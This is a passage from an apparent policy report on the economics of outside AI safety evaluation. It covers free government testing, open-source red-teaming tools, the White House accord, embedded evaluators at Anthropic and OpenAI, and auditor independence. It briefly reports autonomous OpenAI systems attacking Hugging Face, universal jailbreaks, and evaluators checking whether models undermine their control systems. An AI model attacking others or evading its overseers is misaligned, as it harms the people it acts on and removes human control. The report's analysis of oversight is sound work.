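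The Forum's members seem to want a limited amount of outside work. Its report describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work. Assessors might repeat a full set of tests when the risk is high and resources allow, but they would more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. For a model far from any threshold, a little targeted checking may be enough. Demand should therefore rise as more models approach the thresholds, even if the number of developers stays the same.

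A new supplier must also pay for security before it has a client to charge for it. The Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only the minimum they need. It says that few organisations can do this work at present, and that the field cannot reach the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models, although the Forum's own members are the companies best placed to pay.

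The report is good evidence of what developers find useful, but not of how much they will buy. It contains no budgets and recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". It also leaves out broader auditing and checks on legal compliance, which may turn out to be a large part of the paid work.

### Free testing from governments and charities

Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to take part in the most sensitive model tests. Public bodies in Britain and the United States already do, at taxpayers' expense.

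*Our 2025 year in review*, by the UK AI Security Institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), says that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by December 2025. Its biological red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different subjects. The British government has agreements with both companies and with Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, which also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The institute added Microsoft in May 2026, for work that includes testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its findings feed into its day-to-day dealings with AI companies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and a private consultant would charge for that kind of advice.

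The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, a level of access that a private evaluator would struggle to match.

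The American programme is voluntary, and not every developer takes part. In June 2026 Meta had still not joined, although OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The White House then finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

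Free supply on this scale could take a lot of work from private firms. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. That is more than the $45 million a year that nine developers would spend on outside audits in the earlier example. Not all of the British budget competes with private evaluators, though, because the institute also does research and supports other people's.

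The American centre is much weaker. Its $10 million would pay for between 17 and 33 of the cheapest audits on Brundage and colleagues' scale. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press (AP) found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may well believe in the centre's work, but it would also benefit from better free testing.

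Government testing competes most directly with private specialists in biology and cybersecurity, where they would otherwise have the strongest case for being hired. It does much less for a hospital that wants to know whether its own system is safe, or for an investor who wants to know whether a developer follows its own rules. Third parties also can't rely on an evaluation that isn't published.

Nonprofit evaluators create a similar problem for commercial firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, so a firm that needs to charge developers for comparable work may be competing with one that does it for free. Donors can keep such an organisation going even if no developer would pay its full costs. Their funding makes more evaluation available, but it also makes it hard to judge how much developers would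 be willing to pay.

### Free tools

Anyone can also download free software for testing AI products. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools with six commercial platforms. The open-source tools include garak from the chipmaker NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, A.I.G from the Chinese company Tencent and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. Garak scans a model for common weaknesses, while security teams can use PyRIT to script attacks that span several turns of conversation.

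Developers can also get filters for free. Meta has released the weights of Llama Guard, so companies can run it on their own computers to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

Many of the organisations behind these tools do not need to make money from them. The British institute has a public mission, and NVIDIA and Microsoft presumably gain if companies feel confident enough to use more AI. An independent firm whose only product is a scanner has no other source of income. Among the six commercial platforms, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which run from a free plan to $1,499 a month, with custom prices for large companies. The top listed price is far below the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic frontier audit.

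Users of free software still have to choose the tests, judge whether a failure matters and fix the problem. Some tools also need careful handling. Agent Security Index warns against putting A.I.G's web platform on the public internet, because it has no login protection. And a bank that runs garak on its own chatbot is still assessing itself, so the results may not convince its regulator, even if they help its engineers a great deal.

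### Does free supply shrink the market?

Free help can hurt a supplier by replacing its work, but it can also cut the supplier's costs and create better-informed customers. The invented supplier in the previous section shows how large one effect would have to be to offset the other. It had six clients and a fixed cost of $6 million a year. Its work was worth $5 million to each client and cost $2 million to deliver, and the supplier kept half of the $3 million gain from each deal.

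Suppose a government institute now does $2 million worth of that work for each client for free. If the supplier keeps offering the same service, its work is worth only $3 million more than the free alternative. The gain from each deal falls to $1 million, and the six clients together contribute $3 million towards the fixed cost. Free tools would have to halve that fixed cost for the supplier to break even. The supplier would do better to drop the duplicated work. If its delivery cost then fell in proportion, to $1.2 million, the clients would contribute $5.4 million and free tools would need to save it only $600,000.

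Lower costs also let in competitors. A few people with Inspect and some rented computing power can start an evaluation firm without first writing their own testing system. This is good for buyers, but if ten new firms use the same tools to compete for the same six developers, each will win fewer clients and have less say over the price.

There is better reason to expect growth among deployers, many of whom don't yet know what to test for. Beaumont says that the British institute's tools lower the barrier to high-quality evaluation. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, shows developers how to test models with NVIDIA's free scanner, using an internal chatbot built on an open model as its example. A company that finds twenty failures this way may want someone to tell it which three are serious. Giskard, another supplier, offers a free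 testing library alongside a commercial platform, presumably hoping that some users will pay for more, but none of these sources shows how many do.

Free public methods can also give buyers a standard to put in a contract. In November 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with a model than without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. A buyer could ask rival suppliers to follow the same method and then compare their prices and skill. A government institute can also be a supplier's partner as well as its competitor. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with NIST's CAISSI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

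If free tests cover only what is easy to measure, buyers who have seen just a simple score may not understand why a fuller assessment costs so much more. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His complaint is plausible, though Booz Allen has an interest in making it because it evaluates AI for clients.

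Free supply probably replaces more paid work than it creates among frontier developers, especially in biology and cybersecurity, because they already know what to ask for. Among deployers, it seems more likely to create paid work, though this may be advice and monitoring rather than standard tests.

### When a developer buys the supplier

Promptfoo had many customers of the kind that frontier evaluators lack. Ian Webster started it in his spare time while leading a team at the chat company Discord that built products on language models, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. A software team lists its test prompts, the models to try and its criteria for a good answer in a file, and Promptfoo runs the tests whenever the team changes its product. It can also generate attacks to test the product against. The company had 23 staff, and Webster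 and D'Angelo say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). A week later Promptfoo told its users it had joined OpenAI.

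The founders promised to keep serving existing customers, keep the tool open source and keep supporting other companies' models. Eight months later the free tool was still being maintained. Agent Security Index found a new release from 25 October, code changes as recent as 9 November and the same permissive licence. The free edition allowed up to 10,000 test probes a month. These findings cover only the free software, and companies that paid for support may have had a different experience.

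The clearest disruption was to users of OpenAI's own testing product, Evals. In June OpenAI (2026) said it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo, apparently preferring a tool it had bought to one it had made. In its guide, OpenAI explains how users can rebuild their tests by hand and warns that some scores may not match the old ones.

Promptfoo's other users now depend on OpenAI, which competes with some of their model suppliers. A bank that builds on Claude may not like testing its system with OpenAI's software. The risk is smaller than it was for Scale AI's customers after Meta's investment, because users can run Promptfoo on their own computers without giving OpenAI their results. They can also inspect the code, and the licence lets anyone copy it and develop it independently if OpenAI neglects it.

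The purchase matters more to people who read the test results. OpenAI plans to include testing and compliance records in Frontier, so one company could supply the agent, the test and the evidence that the agent passed. That will be convenient for many customers and good enough for some. Independent suppliers will have to persuade Frontier customers to pay for something similar to what the platform already includes. Larger software companies have already bought, or agreed to buy, three of the six commercial platforms in the Agent Security Index comparison.

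Developers can also get a supplier's skills without buying the company, as Meta did when it hired staff from Virtue AI. The outright purchase of Promptfoo at least left its users with a maintained product. A firm that sells independent judgement could not survive a sale in the same way. If OpenAI bought METR, the same people could run the same tests, but as an internal team, so their reports on OpenAI would no longer be third-party assurance.

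## Pledges and laws that lead frontier developers to hire outsiders

When a law or public pledge requires a frontier developer to hire an outsider, outside firms no longer compete with the developer's in-house team for that work. The developer cannot meet the requirement with its own staff, however good they are, so the outside work is worth at least as much to it as avoiding the penalty or embarrassment of refusing.

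The duty makes a sale likely, but the sale can still be small. Annual spending equals

covered companies × assessments per company per year × price per assessment.

If six companies each bought one basic AAL-1 audit a year at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, suppliers would together receive between $1.8 million and $3.6 million a year. Quarterly audits at the same price would bring in four times as much, so suppliers' revenue depends heavily on whether a rule sets how often developers must hire an outside auditor.

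A vague duty also holds the price down. Suppose a rule requires only "an independent audit", and both an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 and a deeper AAL-2 audit at $1 million would count. A developer that thinks the deeper audit is worth $500,000 more will still buy the basic one, because the deeper one costs $700,000 more. The careful auditor no longer competes with the developer's own staff, but must now compete with the cheapest firm whose report is acceptable.

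### From the July incident to the December deadlines

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the details alarmed the AI field, and two outside evaluators investigated.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He offered evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

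Within days, Anthropic named Accenture as its partner. Faculty, the consultancy's specialist AI business, will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Together that averages $400 million a year, almost nine times the $45 million that nine developers would spend on outside audits in the earlier example. But this investment is only an expectation, and it is for building capacity, much of it presumably inside Accenture, so small specialists may get little of the money. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*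 (2026).

OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often give software companies the same chance, but the principle also gives OpenAI some influence over when bad news appears.

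On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company is to monitor risks, set up controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

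The accord added few potential customers. Five of its six signatories were already known as frontier developers, and the sixth, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers have not signed.

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

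The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

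Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor that helps write the standards in January will then be judging its own work. An auditor that does not help will have to accept the company's criteria or apply criteria from elsewhere.

The December deadline may not lead some signatories to buy anything new. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill the accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible, and Anthropic already has three evaluators. Any of the remaining signatories (Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia) might be able to name an assessor it already uses.

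### What evaluators may see and publish

Before these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the labs, said information about a model's risk often overlaps with what a company considers its intellectual property. For example, if a new training method makes a model more dangerous, an evaluator may struggle to explain the danger without describing the method.

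| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, announced in October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
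| What the evaluator can still disclose | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can remove much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

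Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. They may accept this from METR, which has evaluated frontier models for years. A new firm would find a similar report much harder to sell, because readers would have neither the evidence nor a track record to judge it by. Heavy redaction probably favours evaluators that are already well known.

The access led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's decision to publish this suggests it was doing more than confirming Anthropic's account.

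OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

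The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because developers may use a model themselves for months before they sell it. If Transluce finds a problem in such a model, it can tell OpenAI and the committee but can't warn the public, even if this is the riskier internal model that Brundage and colleagues worry about.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer and broader project. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine the systems that control them during training, testing and OpenAI's own daily use. It will also check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

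Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not already approved, which might lead an employee with a safety concern to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

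Goodfire's agreement looks more like ordinary contract work. Its interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The sale would have left OpenAI with three outside assessors instead of four.

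METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

These projects are important, but they employ few people. Six Apollo staff working for four months is two person-years of work. If all six signatories bought a project of that size every year, they would employ 12 people full time. If each hosted a team of six all year, the total would be 36, not counting managers and support staff.

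Developers' fear of leaks could make the work more expensive. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an organisation can evidently still work with more than one developer. But even a rule that applied only to individuals would force an organisation with evaluators embedded at two laboratories to keep a separate team for each. The teams could share software and management, but not the organisation's scarcest experts.

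### Duties to disclose and duties to hire

Laws on frontier developers mostly require them to publish information, and a developer can often do that without paying an outsider.

| Instrument | Developers it covers | What they must disclose | Must they hire an outsider? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Makers of models with "systemic risk"; the Code applies to signatories | Safety framework and model reports, to the EU's AI Office | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
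| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk assessments, serious incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Roadmap for safety controls | Yes, by 31 December 2026 | None, because it is voluntary |

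California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The larger ones must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how much they involved third-party evaluators, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

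Disclosure can still create some demand. A developer may not want to say publicly that no third party was involved when its rivals can name METR. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious legal department might pay for an outside check of the company's claims before publishing them. Neither motive determines how much the developer buys or how thorough the work must be.

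California has twice come close to requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 1047 would have done so from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have done so from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill. Developers can mostly use their own staff to comply with the final law, so it doesn't guarantee auditors annual work.

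As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The Act does not require developers to hire an assessor, but the office could increase demand indirectly if its staff question developers' claims and developers want outside evidence to support their answers.

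The European Union comes closest to legally requiring developers to hire outsiders. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them, but the testing can be internal. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models in addition to doing their own testing.

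The Code makes two exceptions. A developer does not need an external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This lowers the number of assessments per company, because a developer could release several modest updates and argue that each is as safe as the last. A developer is also exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

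That second exception gives established evaluators unusual influence over demand for their services. While qualified firms are scarce, a developer can plausibly report that it found none. Each new firm that answers the call with the right skills and security makes that report less plausible, so some growth in the number of qualified firms could itself increase demand. This effect depends on the AI Office checking whether the search was serious and whether the developer turned down a suitable candidate.

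The Code also doesn't cover every developer. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can try to show compliance in other ways, including more internal testing. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so the Code's hiring provision now has some legal force. Deployers face separate laws on the use of AI in fields such as medicine and employment.

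### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. But if the criticism is right, a signatory can choose the cheapest or most favourable report it can defend in public.

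Goodfire is a separate company with real expertise, but its main audience at OpenAI is the team whose models it studies. Readers of the accord could therefore disagree about whether it is an outside evaluator or a contractor. The distinction would matter little at OpenAI, which has three other assessors, but much more at a company that hired only one firm on similar terms and announced that it had met the deadline.

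Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent quality review. These would shut out some firms that do superficial assessments and help buyers compare offers. They could also favour established audit firms over small research groups, depending on who writes the qualifications. A test of accounting-style procedures would suit Schellman better than METR, while a test of skill at finding hidden model behaviour would favour METR. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise, which suggests developers may have to hire teams from more than one firm.

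Evaluators have begun to write their own definition of independence. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. The second problem is probably harder to fix, because evaluators know without being threatened that a developer can always choose not to renew their contract.

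There is still a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments. Embedded evaluation is new, and in September Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A legislature that wrote detailed rules then would have had to guess. If it had guessed badly, developers might have spent years buying reports that met the rules but were of little use to readers. The pilots should give lawmakers more to work from. For example, once Transluce publishes a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, lawmakers can use it to start drafting a list of minimum rights.

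Voluntary agreements are also quick. METR published its assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced its access, and OpenAI had signed four assessors about two months after Altman's promise. The Frontier Model Forum described a shortage of organisations that can do the work securely, and an immediate mandate might have run into it. The US government also prefers voluntary agreements. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

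Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access, but the company settled on a set of narrower pilots, and nobody could enforce the original promise. OpenAI had meanwhile fired three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz is more generous. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, but he agrees that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. A supplier that hired staff in September because of that promise would have overestimated the work on offer.

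### Whether this demand will last

Much of the work that OpenAI has agreed to ends within months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The accord's published deadlines require a company to hire an auditor but not to keep one.

The hypothetical supplier from earlier has six clients and breaks even at four if it keeps half of the gain from each deal. Suppose each contract has an 80% chance of being renewed every year. Without new clients, the supplier can expect to have 4.8 clients after one year and 3.8 after two, at which point it would be losing money. If it sells only to the accord's signatories, its only potential new clients are companies that have just left and those that have never hired it.

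Public attention may also fade. The September promises followed an alarming attack, and after a quiet year developers could see outside evaluation as an expense to trim. A new attack would have the opposite effect, but suppliers cannot predict one well enough to plan their payroll around it.

Some pressures should last longer. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings, and a developer preparing to sell shares has good reason not to drop its evaluators just beforehand. The public has also seen from METR's reports what this kind of access can produce, so if Anthropic ended the arrangement now, people would ask what it did not want METR to see. This pressure does less to protect the scope of access, because few readers would notice if next year's evaluators saw two fewer models.

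The EU Code's external evaluations are probably the most durable of these sources of demand, at least among signatories. They recur as developers release significantly riskier models, and the AI Act's fines apply whether or not a chief executive still supports outside evaluation. Even so, the exceptions give developers considerable room to avoid them.

Leading developers will probably keep some outside evaluators but continue to decide most of what they examine and how often. That could support a few well-known organisations, particularly nonprofits with other income, but a firm with high fixed costs and no other customers could not safely rely on it. A binding requirement for audits of a minimum depth would create more dependable demand. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the accord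 required an annual audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level, the six signatories would have to spend at least $6 million a year in total, even if they disliked the previous year's findings.

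## Who pays the assessor, and what dependence on a few clients does to independence

Even if a law made every frontier developer buy an annual audit, each developer could still choose and pay its own auditor. This is called the client-pays model. Accounting firms and credit-rating agencies mostly work this way, and it suits AI assurance because developers have the money and control access to their systems. But people who rely on a report want to hear about problems that the company paying for it would often rather not hear about.

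### How a paying client can bias a report

When a developer chooses its own evaluator, the findings can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five qualified evaluators could assess a model, and four of them would conclude that it has crossed a danger threshold. An evaluator picked at random would report this 80% of the time. A developer that knows the five firms' views can hire the fifth and get an honest, reassuring report every time.

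A developer can also get a reassuring report from an honest evaluator by choosing what the evaluator tests. An evaluator hired to check whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons may do that well and never look at how the company guards the model's weights. Readers may then feel reassured about risks the evaluator didn't examine. A small budget has a similar effect, since two weeks of testing will usually turn up fewer faults than two months.

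The hope of being hired again can sway an evaluator's judgement calls, perhaps without the evaluator noticing. One such call is how many failed attempts to allow before concluding that a model can't do something. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, so their staff may still own shares in those companies that they cannot yet sell. Other staff may hope to work for a developer later.

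Refusing the developer's money removes only some of these pressures, because the assessor still needs access to the next model, as Brundage and colleagues point out. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay whose author works with the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies at all, despite claiming to be.

That seems too strong, given that METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold. But we can't tell from one published disagreement how many other findings an evaluator softened or never pursued.

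*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent work cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, meaning that people with a conflict of interest step aside. A ban on result-dependent pay would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it would not stop the developer from rehiring a lenient evaluator.

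### Why many clients protect an auditor

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo made the classic argument that being paid by clients need not corrupt an auditor. Her paper *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Discovery depends mainly on the auditor's competence, and reporting on the auditor's independence.

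An auditor that already knows a client's systems can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer could. This makes the client worth keeping, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. But the auditor's other clients hire it partly because outsiders trust its reports, and it could lose them too if a scandal destroyed that trust. An auditor with more clients therefore has more income to lose if someone catches it cheating.

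Some invented numbers show how much this depends on having many clients. Let each client be worth *R* to the auditor, and let the auditor have *n* similar clients. A critical report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, an expected cost of 0.5*R*. A softened report carries a 10% chance of exposure, after which half of the other clients leave. Its expected cost is

0.1 × 0.5 × (*n* − 1) × *R* = 0.05(*n* − 1)*R*.

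Being honest would cost the auditor 0.5*R*. By softening the report, it would expect to lose 5*R* if it had 101 clients, but only 0.25*R* if it had six. Under these assumptions, honesty is more profitable only for an auditor with more than 11 clients, and there may not be 11 frontier developers to serve.

The field's small size could also keep auditors honest. Everyone in frontier AI would hear about a dishonest report, so exposure might drive away all of an auditor's other clients instead of half. An auditor with six clients would then expect to lose as much from dishonesty as it gained. But 10% may be too high an estimate of the chance of exposure, because an evaluator can plausibly blame a missed danger on the difficulty of the tests. DeAngelo's argument also assumes that other clients want an auditor with a reputation for honesty. A developer that only needs a name to put on a White House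 form might prefer a lenient one.

Having many clients does not guarantee honesty either. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, as a warning about financial dependence. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the firm's Houston office depended on Enron much more, because Enron was its largest client. The threat of losing other clients did not prevent the scandal, although they did leave afterwards, much as DeAngelo's theory would predict.

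### The 15% threshold

Fee dependence is the share of an assessor's income that comes from one client. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, in its *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, sets a fee dependence threshold of 15% for audits of "public interest entities" such as listed companies, banks and insurers.

The IESBA Code, the international ethics code for accountants, limits how long an audit firm can depend on one client. If a public interest entity, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must decide whether having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence. If so, it must have the review done. After five such years, the firm must stop auditing that client, unless there is a compelling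 public-interest reason to continue and the relevant regulator or professional body agrees. For other audit clients, the threshold is 30%.

The Code covers audits of financial statements, so it does not bind an AI evaluator that isn't an accounting firm. But its limit on income from a single client would be hard to meet in the frontier market. An evaluator with equal contracts from all six signatories of the White House accord, and no other clients, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is over the limit. It would need at least seven equal clients, at 14.3% each, to comply.

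The invented supplier from earlier sections charged each frontier client $3.5 million a year. To keep that client at 15% or less, it needs total income of at least $23.3 million. This is how much it would have to earn elsewhere:

| Frontier clients | Share of income from each, with no other customers | Other income needed to meet the 15% test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | $2.3 million |
| 5 | 20% | $5.8 million |
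| 4 | 25% | $9.3 million |
| 3 | 33.3% | $12.8 million |
| 2 | 50% | $16.3 million |

A firm with six frontier clients would need 24 deployers paying $100,000 each, while a firm with three would need 129. Customers elsewhere in the economy can therefore make a firm more independent and more likely to survive. The five-year limit in the accounting rule would also suit a young evaluator because it allows time to find those customers.

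Fee share is still a crude measure of dependence. Losing one of six clients cost that supplier a sixth of its revenue but half its profit, so a client that provides 15% of revenue can matter far more than its share suggests. Fee share also excludes any other business between the assessor and the client, which is the main difficulty with Anthropic's largest evaluator.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

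The best evidence on client-paid audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, the state already limited how many plants an auditor could take on and how many years in a row an auditor could audit the same plant.

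These limits were not working. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. Independent teams sent by the researchers measured the same kind of emissions and found that 59% broke the limit. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly put about half of the plants into a new system with several changes:

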